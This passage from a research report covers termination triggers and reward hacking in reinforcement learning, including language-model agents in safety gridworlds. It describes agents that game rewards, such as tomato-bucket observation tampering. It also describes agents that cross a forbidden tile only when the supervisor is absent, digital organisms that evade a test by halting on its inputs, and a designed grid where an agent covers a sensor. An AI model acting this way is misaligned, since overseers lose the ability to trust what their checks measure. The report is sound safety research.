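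Frye and Feige also tested the off-switch grid. After the simulated human had answered 50 questions, the agent's preferred route did not include the button in any of 100 trials. The human judged the button press itself and never favoured it, so the agent learned from direct judgments of the unwanted action. A designer who relies on a sensor usually can't observe that action directly.

In the tomato-watering grid, the agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, and the hidden score is the number that really are. An agent standing in the cell with the bucket sees every tomato as watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the tomatoes.

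The bucket changes both the agent's observations and its reward, whereas a robot that falls on its forearms changes only the torso sensor's reading. In both cases, though, nothing the learner receives during training distinguishes the false reading from a true one. Leike and colleagues concede that the test can look unfair, because the agent has no way to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters the whole garden.

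### Language-model agents in the same grids

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models in these grids, presenting each grid as text. The prompt identified the model's symbol and listed its possible moves, but did not include the goal, the rewards or the hazards. They first ran four models released in 2025 for 100 episodes each, without training them on the grids. The table gives the average reward followed by the average hidden score.

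| Model | Absent supervisor | Off-switch | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −46.6 / −45.9 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | −33.4 / −17.8 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −8.9 / 30.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | −1.6 / 41.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

In the supervisor grid, the gap between reward and hidden score can't show whether a model exploited the supervisor's absence, because always crossing and crossing only when the supervisor is absent both produce an average gap of 15 points. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. Consistent with this, GPT-5-mini's reward of 28.1 and hidden score of 13.4 are much closer to the always-cross policy's 32 and 17 than to the selective policy's 44 and 29. To distinguish the two policies, a designer has to count crossings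 separately for supervised and unsupervised episodes.

Some safe-looking scores may partly reflect poor play. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had identical scores on the tomato grid, which suggests it didn't profit from the bucket, but it also watered few plants. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to the best hidden score on the off-switch grid only by accident: it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after freezing that it must have picked the item up. A model that understood the tile might have headed for the button instead.

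The missing instructions probably explain some of the failures. On another grid, the agent should complete laps of a track. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score there rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when its instructions included this goal. The Thinking version scored 48.4 without that instruction.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on four of the grids. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts (here, four) from the same starting point and reinforces the ones that did better than the rest. Before training, every model scored near the minimum on the supervisor grid, with little or no gap between reward and hidden score. After training, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and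 a hidden score of about 25 in a run that stopped before it fully converged.

An agent that always crosses can't average a hidden score above 17, so the largest model, which scored higher, must have taken the long route in some episodes. Its two scores are close to the 44 and 29 of selective crossing, so it seems to have learned roughly what A2C and Rainbow learned. It was safer than the smaller models by the hidden score, but its behaviour depended more on whether anyone was watching.

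Çağatan and Zhao think the models failed because they explored poorly, settling on a rewarding shortcut before trying the alternatives. They gave the learner finer feedback on individual steps, prompted the models to explore, showed them more of their own history, and rewarded randomness in their outputs, but none of this changed the outcome. Poor exploration could explain why a model crosses in front of the supervisor, since the long route would earn it 24 points more. But unsupervised crossings earn 6 points more than the safe route, so an agent that explored perfectly would learn them too.

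One of the four training grids, Island Navigation, does end episodes on an unsafe event. The agent has to reach a goal without entering the surrounding water, and entering the water ends the episode. Language models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, which is the sign problem from the previous section. Çağatan and Zhao say the models seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, since both end the episode. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the real goal and scored about 45, but the result did not hold across seeds.

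The four larger models in the first experiment did not have this problem, and averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 on this grid without training. A model's competence at the task seems to strongly affect how a negative step reward interacts with termination.

Agents that end up safe may still have many accidents while learning. Frye and Feige found that an agent using ordinary reinforcement learning entered the water about 2,300 times on average before it found the best route. When the agent asked the simulated human for approval in unfamiliar places, the average fell to 0.6, though this took 49 questions. Such accidents do little harm in a simulator, which is a good reason to test there first.

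### Learning from a one-bit danger signal

A learner can infer very little from a termination about what went wrong. Gallego studied how much a language model can learn from a similarly sparse signal. The model's weights stay fixed, and it learns by revising a short list of written rules between attempts. In each attempt, it plans a full sequence of moves, then receives the resulting reward and a one-bit warning for each dangerous step. Unlike a termination, the warning doesn't end the episode.

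Gallego ran three rounds of three episodes with three seeds, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On the off-switch grid, the warning fired when the agent stepped on the button. Claude then took the direct route in every seed, triggered no warnings, and scored 42 in uninterrupted episodes. Versions without the warnings went through the button and scored 38. In its written rules, Claude called the button a hazard and the interruption tile safe to cross. Gemini's median was 14 both with and without the warnings, so there is no sign that they helped it.

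On the supervisor grid, Gemini took the long route and scored 41 in every seed. Gallego's discussion gives the same figure for Claude, but his results table shows a median hidden score of 25 for Claude, with a range from 17 to 41. Claude's median number of warnings was still zero. The warning fires when the hidden score falls below the reward, which happens only when the supervisor is away, so crossing in front of the supervisor doesn't trigger it.

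Judging by the totals for each route, one of the three Claude seeds probably took the long route three times in the last round, another crossed the tile twice under supervision and drew no warning, and the third crossed in all three episodes, once unsupervised, and drew one warning. Someone counting warnings would have judged two of the seeds safe, although one of them had crossed the tile in most of its episodes. The supervised crossings reduced the agent's visible reward, so the missing warnings came from a gap in the detector rather than from the agent learning to evade it.

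Gallego also tested a version that learned from reward alone. After every episode, its prompt included a statement that there had been no safety warnings, whatever the agent had done, as if the detector had a recall of zero. With Claude on the lap-racing grid, this version ended with a median hidden score of −10, compared with 20 for a fixed prompt with no learning. Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes behaviour worse. The false reassurance may also have contributed, and testing a version without any statement about warnings would help separate the two effects.

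False alarms did less damage on average. When half of all harmless steps produced a false warning, Claude's hidden score fell by an average of 15% across five grids. The drop was largest in the supervisor grid, where the score fell from 41 to 17 once the false-alarm rate reached 20%. Missed events matter more for termination rules, but Gallego did not test them. Gallego expects them to be worse than false alarms, because a model can detect that false warnings are inconsistent but has nothing to detect when a warning is missing.

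His text-based versions of the grids also show how easily a test can fail to give the agent a reason to evade. In one, an agent reviews documents and can skim them when no auditor is present. Skimming earns a reward of only 27 even with the auditor away, while careful work earns 39. The version of the agent that learned from reward alone correctly chose careful work. Before running a test of evasion, the designer should check that evasion would earn more than safe behaviour.

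### Digital organisms that stopped replicating under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes the closest match to removal on detection, an experiment by Charles Ofria with digital organisms. These are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, but improvements in replication speed got in the way. So he set the system to pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's replication speed in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

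Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. Fast mutants survived only if they happened to halt on those inputs. In this report's terms, faster replication was the event Ofria wanted to prevent, a fast reading in the test was the trigger, and deletion took the place of termination.

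Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This removed the cue and helped, but replication rates still rose. Organisms now performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, at random. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, which it faced only once, and if it passed, it could keep replicating faster afterwards. With ten independent tests, its chance of passing all of them would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

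The fix that worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and delete, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because this measured replication throughout the organism's life, halting during a separate test no longer helped.

The researchers' own account gives no figures for how fast the rates rose or how often the behaviour evolved. The case also involved evolution rather than reinforcement learning, but both favour variants that avoid removal, so it is good evidence that removing what a test detects can select for passing the test. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen to a robot in training.

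### A grid with a sensor that the agent can cover

None of these experiments trains a reinforcement-learning agent in an environment where an imperfect detector ends the episode and the agent can affect what the detector registers. An experiment in the following grid would do so. The returns below are calculated, and the agent's behaviour is predicted.

```
C  A  .  H  G
#  .  #  #  .
#  .  #  #  .
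#  .  .  .  .
```

The agent starts at A, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 points for reaching the goal, G. The symbol # marks a wall, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Entering H is the unsafe event. A sensor monitoring H ends the episode when the agent enters it, but stepping on C covers the sensor for the rest of the episode. For the hidden score, the designer can deduct 30 points for each entry into H, whether or not the sensor is covered, as the supervisor grid does for its punishment tile.

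| Behaviour | Steps | Reward | Hidden score | Entered H | Trigger fired | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 9 | 41 | 41 | No | No | Yes |
| Watched shortcut | 2 | −2 | −32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covered shortcut | 5 | 45 | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staying away from H and G | 100 | −100 | −100 | No | No | No |

The last three columns identify each behaviour without relying on either score. With only 13 open cells and a sensor that is either covered or not, the agent has at most 26 situations to learn about, so the designer can compute the best policy before training. The best policy is to cover the sensor, which earns 4 points more than the safe route. The sensor still works as built, so this counts as evasion and not tampering. To imitate a forearm landing more closely, the designer could replace C with a second entrance to H that is outside the sensor's view and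 also makes the route 5 steps long.

Control runs would show whether the agent covers the sensor because of the termination rule. If stepping on C has no effect, a trained agent should take the long way round. If the designer removes the sensor, the agent should ignore C and take the 3-step shortcut for 47 points. An agent that still visits C in these versions is probably doing so for some other reason, much as Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked into the interruption tile. The agent's input should also show whether the sensor is covered. Otherwise, a policy without memory can't act differently when it returns to A after covering the sensor.

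The grid has the same early problem as Island Navigation. Until the agent learns to reach the goal, it scores better by entering H (−2 points) than by wandering (−100). A penalty of more than 98 points when the trigger fires would remove this incentive without changing the comparison between 41 and 45. The designer could also start with an agent that already knows how to reach the goal in similar grids, as Frye and Feige did in most of their experiments.

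The designer can vary the incentive to cover the sensor by moving C further from the start. Each extra cell adds two steps to the covered route, which earns 45 points with C one cell away, 43 at two cells and 41 at three, where it ties with the safe route. A learner that responds to the incentive should cover the sensor at the two shorter distances and stop beyond three cells. If it never covers the sensor, even with C one cell away, it probably didn't explore enough to find the combination, and the designer has learned little about the rule.

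Now add a second detector that the agent can't cover, and suppose that it catches a fraction $p$ of entries into H. On the covered route, the agent reaches H at step 4, so being caught leaves it with −4 points. Its expected return is

$$45(1-p) - 4p = 45 - 49p$$

This falls below the safe route's 41 when $p$ exceeds 4/49, or about 8.2%. The general break-even rule gives the same threshold, but the designer can use the grid to check whether a real learner follows it.

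Discounting raises the threshold. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Leike and colleagues used, the returns become about 37.5 for the safe route, 43.1 for the covered route and −3.9 for being caught. The second detector then has to catch about 12% of entries, about 1.5 times the undiscounted threshold. A penalty lowers the threshold. If both detectors carry a penalty of 98 points, the undiscounted threshold drops to 4/147, or about 2.7%.

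The designer could train agents with $p$ set to 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and record how many settle on each route. The results will probably be noisy near the threshold, since the undiscounted returns differ by only 0.9 points at 10%. They should be clear at 20%, where the covered route earns about 35 points and the safe route 41. At low values of $p$, an agent might also settle on the covered route before the second detector has caught it more than once or twice. Keeping every seed is better than dropping the worst quarter, because the dropped runs could be those in which the agent learned to evade the sensor or gave up on the task.

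## Setting termination rules for simulated robots

A designer can list every unsafe event in a gridworld in advance, but a simulated robot can damage itself in too many ways to list. Its designer has to pick a few measurements to stand in for damage, then decide how training should respond when one crosses a limit. The choice of measurements determines which harms can go undetected, and the response mostly affects how well the robot learns and whether it keeps attempting the task.

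### What the usual triggers miss

Four kinds of trigger are common in robot learning, and each has its own blind spots and false alarms.

| Trigger | Unsafe event it can miss | Harmless event that can set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force on the torso | A landing on a wrist or forearm | Leaning on a door frame |
| Base height below a minimum | A collision while standing upright | Crouching under an obstacle |
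| Base tilt beyond a limit | A slide on the hips with the torso upright | Climbing onto a platform |
| Joint speed, angle or torque | A blow to a rigid part, such as a camera housing | A brief torque spike within what the motor can take |

Using several triggers together leaves fewer unsafe postures undetected, since a policy has to find one that sets off none of them. But it also increases false alarms. If six triggers each fire wrongly in 2% of episodes, independently of one another, about 11% of episodes end by mistake.

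A simulated robot's termination trigger only has to work during training, so its designer can use anything the physics engine computes, including quantities that the real robot can't measure. For example, adding a contact sensor to each forearm takes a few lines of code in simulation, even if nobody would fit one to the hardware.

### Six conditions for an exoskeleton

*Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* describes in unusual detail how one team chose its termination triggers. The robot is Atalante, a powered exoskeleton that straps to the legs of people with disabilities and works without crutches. The policy has to keep it standing when pushed. In training, the simulator pushed the robot's pelvis for 0.4 seconds every few seconds, with a peak force of 800 newtons. An episode lasted up to 60 seconds and ended early if any of six conditions was met.

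| Condition | The episode ends if | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis pose | The pelvis drops to 0.3 metres, rolls more than 0.4 radians, or pitches outside −0.25 to 0.7 radians | Such movements frighten the wearer and people nearby |
| Foot collision | The footprints come within 0.02 metres of each other | A collision can hurt the patient and damage the robot |
| Joint end stops | A joint reaches its mechanical stop at 0.6 radians per second or more | A hard impact can cause injury or destructive damage |
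| Drift | Within 20 seconds, the robot strays 2 metres along one horizontal axis, 3 metres along the other, or a quarter turn | Space is limited, and the wearer should only have to correct the position occasionally |
| Return to posture | The joints stay too far from the reference posture for 4 seconds | Large movements are acceptable in an emergency if the robot soon cancels them |
| Power | The motors together use 3 kilowatts or more | The hardware has limited power, and the motors can overheat |

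The end-stop condition has the most carefully reasoned threshold. The designers chose to end the episode when a joint hits its stop too fast, rather than whenever it touches the stop. Because the joint controllers are fairly soft and the motors have limited torque, avoiding all contact would have required wide safety margins, and the robot sometimes needs that range of motion to avoid a fall. The designers estimated an acceptable impact speed from experiments on real hardware, but set the other thresholds through qualitative study in simulation. Those thresholds are specific to this robot and depend on the simulator representing dangerous movements accurately.

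The conditions also differ in how closely they track the harm. The foot-collision condition measures something very close to the unsafe event. The power condition is a looser proxy, because heat builds up over time and power is an instantaneous reading. It sums each motor's torque times its speed, so a motor that holds a heavy load without moving adds nothing to the total, although its windings still heat up. A policy could in principle avoid triggering this condition by holding a load without moving. The paper reports no sign that the policy did so.

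Some of these triggers use information that is available in simulation but hard to get on the real robot. The first condition uses pelvis height, which the policy never receives as an input because the exoskeleton can't estimate it reliably from its own sensors.

The designers then tested the method with parts removed. In one run, they replaced the whole reward with a flat +1 per step. Training went about as well for the first 25 million steps, then slowed, and the final policy was slightly worse. The six conditions had therefore specified most of the behaviour on their own. In another run, they removed the conditions meant for safety and transfer to hardware. Training then converged faster, in around 30 million steps, so someone comparing only the training curves would have preferred this version, but the designers judged that the resulting policy would be dangerous on the real device.

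Termination rules can also lead an agent to ignore safety measures in its reward. The designers wanted smooth movements, because vibration can injure patients with fragile bones. They thought a reward for smoothness would be unreliable, because the agent would ignore any reward term that made a fall more likely. They instead added a smoothness term directly to the learner's loss function, where the agent can't trade it against survival.

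In hardware tests, the researchers pushed, pulled and kicked several Atalante units carrying people or dummies of different masses. The policy reliably recovered its balance, even when the robot was pushed at points on its body that had never been pushed in simulation. These tests were qualitative, so they can't show how often the robot came close to any of the six limits. The paper also presents its termination conditions as supplementing, rather than replacing, strict runtime safety guarantees.

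### Contact forces in simulation and on hardware

A force threshold is reliable only if the simulated force is accurate, and simulators often model impacts poorly. If a blow transfers 1 newton-second of momentum within a 5-millisecond step of the physics engine, its average force over that step is 200 newtons. On the real robot, the same blow might last 1 millisecond and average 1,000 newtons. A trigger can also miss an impact if it reads the force only once per policy decision. A policy that acts 50 times a second makes one decision every four steps, so an impact can start and end between readings.

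Agents sometimes exploit errors in contact physics. Dharna and colleagues describe how Baker and co-workers trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf on it, because the engine let them apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground.

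A learned simulator has similar flaws, and they can be harder to inspect. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network that imitated the game. In some runs the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing, and if a fireball began to form, the agent's movements extinguished it, which can't happen in the real game. A designer who trains a network to predict damage and uses its predictions to end episodes would give the policy the same kind of opportunity to exploit the network's errors.

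Policies can also learn to hit the ground hard without finding a clever exploit. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization*, Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2021) trained a small four-legged robot, Solo8, to hop and bound. In the first stage of training, the policy imitated a computed demonstration, and episodes ended if the base tilted too far or any part other than a foot touched the ground. These first-stage policies worked in simulation, but the real robot stood still, shook, or moved with severe impacts. Neither trigger could have discouraged hard footfalls, because feet were allowed to touch the ground and nothing limited the force.

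The second stage kept the same triggers but allowed more tilt. Bogdanovic and colleagues changed almost everything else. They varied the friction and the ground height, the latter by up to 5 centimetres either way, about a fifth of the robot's leg length. They also started episodes from a wider range of positions, rewarded the task directly, and added rewards for smooth contacts and torques. The new policies transferred to hardware without further training and coped with pushes, blocks and a soft mattress. Since the triggers barely changed, the improvement must have come from the other changes, though the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered most.

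These cases are analogues of trigger evasion, but none shows a robot learning to avoid triggering termination while the harm continued. The hide-and-seek and Doom agents exploited their simulators, but no safety trigger shaped what they learned. Solo8 trained under termination rules, and some of its policies produced harmful hard landings that the rules didn't cover, but there is no evidence that the rules encouraged those landings.

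### What a height cutoff specifies

The humanoid described earlier, which slid along on its hips, also shows how much a task can depend on a trigger. Batra and co-workers were searching for varied ways to move forward and classified each gait by the proportion of time each foot spent on the ground. They had assumed that zero was unreachable because a walking robot has to put its feet down. Once they removed the minimum torso height trigger, the search found a gait with values near zero for both feet.

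Besides saving computing time, the cutoff had provided most of the definition of "walk". The rest of the set-up specified forward movement and variety, which a robot can achieve without using its feet. Dharna and colleagues describe resets of this kind as a filter that suppresses other working solutions. The filter is useful, but the designer may not know which solutions it removes.

Other experiments suggest the same. Atalante learned most of its balancing from termination conditions and a flat reward. *CaT*, described next, added one upper limit on the height of a four-legged robot's base, and the robot learned to walk in a crouch.

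A designer can find out what each trigger does by removing the triggers one at a time, retraining, and watching how the robot behaves. If it behaves much as before, the trigger was probably just saving time. If it starts sliding on its hips, the trigger was part of the task definition, and any posture that doesn't set it off satisfies the task as written. The designer can then add the missing requirement to the reward, for example by rewarding forward speed only when the feet carry the robot's weight.

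### Letting the response grow with the violation

Once the designer has chosen the measurements, the simplest response is to end the episode at the first violation. As described earlier, that response taught the four-legged robot in *CaT* nothing, possibly because an untrained robot is always breaking at least one of its limits. *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", gives each step a termination probability that depends on how large the violation is:

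$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

$c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or zero if it is within the limit. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest violation in recent batches of training data, and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. The designer sets $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability the constraint can produce. The learner multiplies current and future reward by $1-\delta$, as in the earlier per-step calculation, while the simulation continues.

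Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres and applies 4. If the largest recent violation was 4 newton-metres over the limit and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.25 × 1/4, or about 6%. Later in training, when the largest violation has shrunk to 1 newton-metre, the same excess gives 25%, so $\delta$ for a given excess rises as the robot improves.

Collisions of the knees or base, and excessive forces on the feet, had a $p_i^{\max}$ of 1. The other constraints started at 0.05 and rose to 0.25. When *CaT* set $p_i^{\max}$ to 1 for every constraint and kept the grading, the robot again earned a reward of 0. Grading by size was evidently not enough, and most constraints also had to be weak early on.

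With the chosen settings, the simulated robot exceeded its torque limit on flat ground 0.5% of the time. A robot trained with a competing constrained-learning method exceeded it 8% of the time and earned less reward (593.2 against 682.9). *CaT* then tested its policies on a real Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. One version rewarded the robot for following a commanded velocity, and another treated failure to follow the command as a constraint violation. A third applied rules about walking style everywhere, while the other two applied them only on flat ground.

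| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average success | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task as reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Task as constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style rules everywhere | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The low figure for sideways stairs in the first row is partly due to task withdrawal on real hardware. *CaT* says that this version often would not walk over them. Standing still reduced its tracking reward but broke no limit. The second version treated standing still when told to move as a violation. The success rate doubled, but the time spent over the torque limit more than tripled. *CaT* suggests that this version was more likely to explore unsafe behaviour to do the task.

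The third row shows a style rule that conflicts with the task. The rule required the robot to keep its base level, but a robot has to tilt to climb a platform. Necessary movements therefore counted as violations, and the robot succeeded less often and exceeded its torque limit more often.

The formula has its own weakness because it uses only the worst violation at each step. If one joint already produces a $\delta$ of 20%, the values for the other constraints can rise to 20% without increasing $\delta$. While a robot is badly violating one constraint, it is therefore penalized less for violating the others.

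### When one scale covers the whole task

Researchers have since applied the method to tasks other than walking. One example from 2026, discussed earlier, is the four-legged lunar robot with an arm. In another, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated spacecraft to catch a tumbling piece of debris and stop its rotation. The spacecraft has two arms ending in flat discs, which it presses against opposite sides of the object. Only friction holds the object, and the policy doesn't receive the object's mass as an input.

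They found that the running scale in the *CaT* formula can make a constraint nearly ineffective in one phase of a task. The scale tracks the largest violation anywhere in the task, but the same quantity may vary far more in one phase than in another. In an invented example, an error reaches 20 units during the approach, while an error of 1 unit already matters during the grasp. With $p_i^{\max}$ at 0.25, the 1-unit error gives a termination probability of 0.25 × 1/20, or about 1%, so the constraint hardly affects the grasp, where precision is needed.

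Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues split each such constraint into a loose limit that always applies and a tight limit that applies only around contact, each with its own scale. A comparison run with a single constraint failed as they had predicted. The full method succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 randomised simulated trials while keeping contact forces, motor loads and collisions within their limits. A designer using *CaT* for any task with distinct phases should plot $\delta$ for each phase, since an average over the episode would hide the problem.

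They also found that the arms could grab the object and pull it towards the spacecraft, when the spacecraft was supposed to fly to the object. Penalties could discourage this shortcut but not rule it out, so they reduced the arm commands to almost nothing until the spacecraft was close. This kind of fix could also help against trigger evasion, because limits on the controls still apply when a policy evades the trigger and so avoids the penalty.

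### Treating a violation as lost survival

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, asked what problem such graded terminations actually solve. They define a continuation probability $\alpha$ for each step and multiply both the reward and the discount factor by it. This is the same construction as in *CaT*, with $\alpha$ in place of $1-\delta$. In their experiments,

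$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda \sum_i c_i}$$

where the $c_i$ are the violations and $\lambda$ sets how severely they count. Because the formula adds up the violations, a second violation always costs something, whatever the size of the first. There is also no running scale for a large violation elsewhere to distort, though the designer has to choose $\lambda$ and put the different violations into comparable units.

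Milosevic and colleagues show that this corresponds to maximising reward subject to a minimum probability of survival, where "survival" means that the imaginary termination hasn't happened by a random time. The designer puts more weight on survival by adding a constant to every reward. In earlier calculations, such constants were a source of accidental bias because they favour long episodes. Here the bias has a precise meaning, since the constant multiplies the survival probability. A reward of 1 minus the effort used already contains a constant of 1, so it includes an incentive to survive that the designer may not have noticed.

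They tested the method on a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, where the violations involved walking speed, ground forces, joint torques and muscle use. One of their algorithms produced a gait as realistic as the best from an existing specialised method. The algorithm reached its best result after 21 million simulation steps, compared with 90 million for the older method, and its training was more stable.

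Milosevic and colleagues prove in general that a single survival probability can't bound total violation, which is an important limit of the construction when damage accumulates. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, a policy that always builds up 0.69 units of violation by the time of evaluation has a 50% survival probability. So does a policy that builds up nothing half of the time and 1,000 units the other half, although its average violation is 500 units. A robot whose gears wear down a little with every impact needs a budget for total wear, which the learner can fully respect only if the policy's input includes how much of the budget is left.

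### What grading leaves alone

Grading helps a robot learn to recover from a mistake. Reducing a joint's excess torque from 4 newton-metres to 2 brings an immediate improvement, so the robot can learn which changes help even while it is still over the limit.

None of this corrects a wrong measurement. Milosevic and colleagues point out that termination in their model is a mathematical event, separate from any physical failure of the system. If a robot lands on its forearms and the torso sensor reads zero, the violation is zero, and so is the termination probability in either formula.

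Grading could even make evasion easier to learn. With a torso-force constraint that has a scale of 400 newtons and a $p_i^{\max}$ of 1, a fall that puts 400 newtons on the chest gives a termination probability of about 100%. Shifting half of that load to the forearms, where force isn't measured, lowers the probability to 50%, and shifting nine-tenths lowers it to 10%. Under the G1's rule, which ends the episode at 1 newton, all three falls end the episode, so a policy gains nothing until it has taken almost all of the load off its chest. Under the graded rule, it benefits from every partial shift. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental finding, but it is a good reason to measure force on the forearms as well before grading any constraint, so that moving the load there would raise a second violation as it lowered the first.

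### The lander that stayed in the air

The response to a trigger can also make a robot give up its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that learn from an emergency stop. A supervisor watches the agent and ends the run if something looks wrong. The agent doesn't know the real reward for the task. It receives −1 for a stop and 0 for every other step.

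In one experiment, a simulated lunar lander had to land safely, and the supervisor stopped it for descending too fast near the ground. RLIF, an existing method that trains the lander only to avoid being stopped, taught it to stay away from the ground altogether, so it was rarely stopped but never landed.

This is task withdrawal rather than trigger evasion, because the supervisor's rule measured the dangerous behaviour correctly and the lander did avoid it. A better sensor would have made no difference. On a real spacecraft, hovering might also be safe only temporarily, because the lander would eventually run out of fuel. A simulation without a fuel limit would never show the crash.

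The geometric argument is a reason to expect this. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible descriptions form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest stops form one face of it. That face contains only the best policy if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, but if the supervisor forbids only one bad action in one state, the face is large and most of the policies on it may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true task reward between two policies on that face. For the lander, this is roughly the difference in reward between landing and hovering.

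Their measure concerns task reward, but a designer could apply the same idea to harm by asking how much the number of unsafe events can vary among policies that never set off the trigger. That number can't vary if the detector is perfect, but with only a torso sensor it can range from no falls to a fall onto the forearms in every episode.

The −1 is probably not essential to the result. RLIF uses maximum-entropy learning, which gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices. When an agent picks from a fixed list of actions, this bonus is never negative, so an agent that ends the episode loses any further bonus. Suppose the bonus averages 0.05 a step, the discount factor is 0.99, and there are no other rewards or penalties. A lander that the supervisor stops after 20 steps collects about 0.9 points. One that lands after 100 steps, ending the episode, collects about 3.2, and one that hovers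 forever collects 5. Termination alone would then discourage landing as well as being stopped.

### Truncation with an explicit penalty

Designers can weaken this effect by treating a stop as a truncation, so that the stop itself does not reduce the agent's return, and then subtracting a penalty they think is right. In the running example from the break-even calculation, the safe policy never sets off the trigger, the plain unsafe policy sets it off in 60% of episodes, and the evasive policy sets it off in 10%.

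| Policy | Termination | Truncation, no penalty | Truncation, penalty of 80 | Truncation, penalty of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Plain unsafe | 52 | 100 | 52 | 4 |
| Evasive | 87 | 95 | 87 | 79 |
| Standing still | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The first and third columns of returns are identical, so in this example termination is equivalent to truncation with a hidden penalty of 80 points, the reward that the agent loses by being stopped. Unlike an explicit penalty, which stays at the value the designer set, the hidden penalty is larger early in an episode than near the end, and it grows as the robot gets better at the task and has more reward to lose. False alarms therefore take away more reward as training progresses, which can push a competent robot towards standing still.

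If episodes are truncated without a penalty, the plain unsafe policy earns more reward than the evasive one, because avoiding the trigger takes effort and brings no benefit. The robot behaves unsafely, but the trigger keeps its ordinary recall and remains useful as a measurement. Truncation without a penalty may be all the designer needs if a fall already loses the robot more task reward than it gains, because the task reward then discourages falling and truncation saves computing time.

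These figures assume that the learner correctly estimates what would have happened after the stop. If every episode ends at the trigger, it has no data from beyond that point and has to extrapolate. It might value a robot lying on the floor almost as highly as one that is walking, and falling would then look harmless. Letting some episodes continue past the trigger would give the learner some evidence of what happens after a fall.

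Truncation wouldn't have made the lander land, though. With a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, a perfect landing and an endless hover both score 0, so something else has to specify the task.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

If the designer can't write down a task reward, an earlier policy can partly fill the gap. Pronovost and colleagues start from a prior policy $\pi_0$, often one trained to imitate demonstrations, which knows something about the task but performs it poorly. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises the expected value of

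$$\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)$$

The first term, $\phi$, is the chance that the supervisor stops the agent at that step. The second, weighted by $\omega$, grows as the new policy diverges from the prior policy. When $\omega$ is very small, the agent first minimises stops, then chooses among the remaining policies as if the reward for each action were the logarithm of its probability under the prior. The agent loses 0.7 points for an action that the prior takes half of the time and 4.6 for one that it takes 1% of the time. If the prior usually tries to land, permanent hovering therefore incurs a large penalty.

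With the same supervisor, RIFT learned to land. It also did better than RLIF in simulations of a two-legged walker and a running robot, most clearly when the prior was good and the stops were not very informative. When every stop came a fixed number of steps late, RIFT still performed well, but RLIF got worse. The weight $\omega$ needed little tuning, since values across one or two orders of magnitude performed nearly as well as the best one.

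The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results. The new policy will have no more stops than the prior, and fewer unless the prior already had the minimum, but the robot won't necessarily do the task better. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing among stop-free policies can be right for every task. To illustrate, they built a prior trained using only the stops. It succeeded in almost 50% of attempts, and RIFT barely changed that figure because the prior contained no further information about the task.

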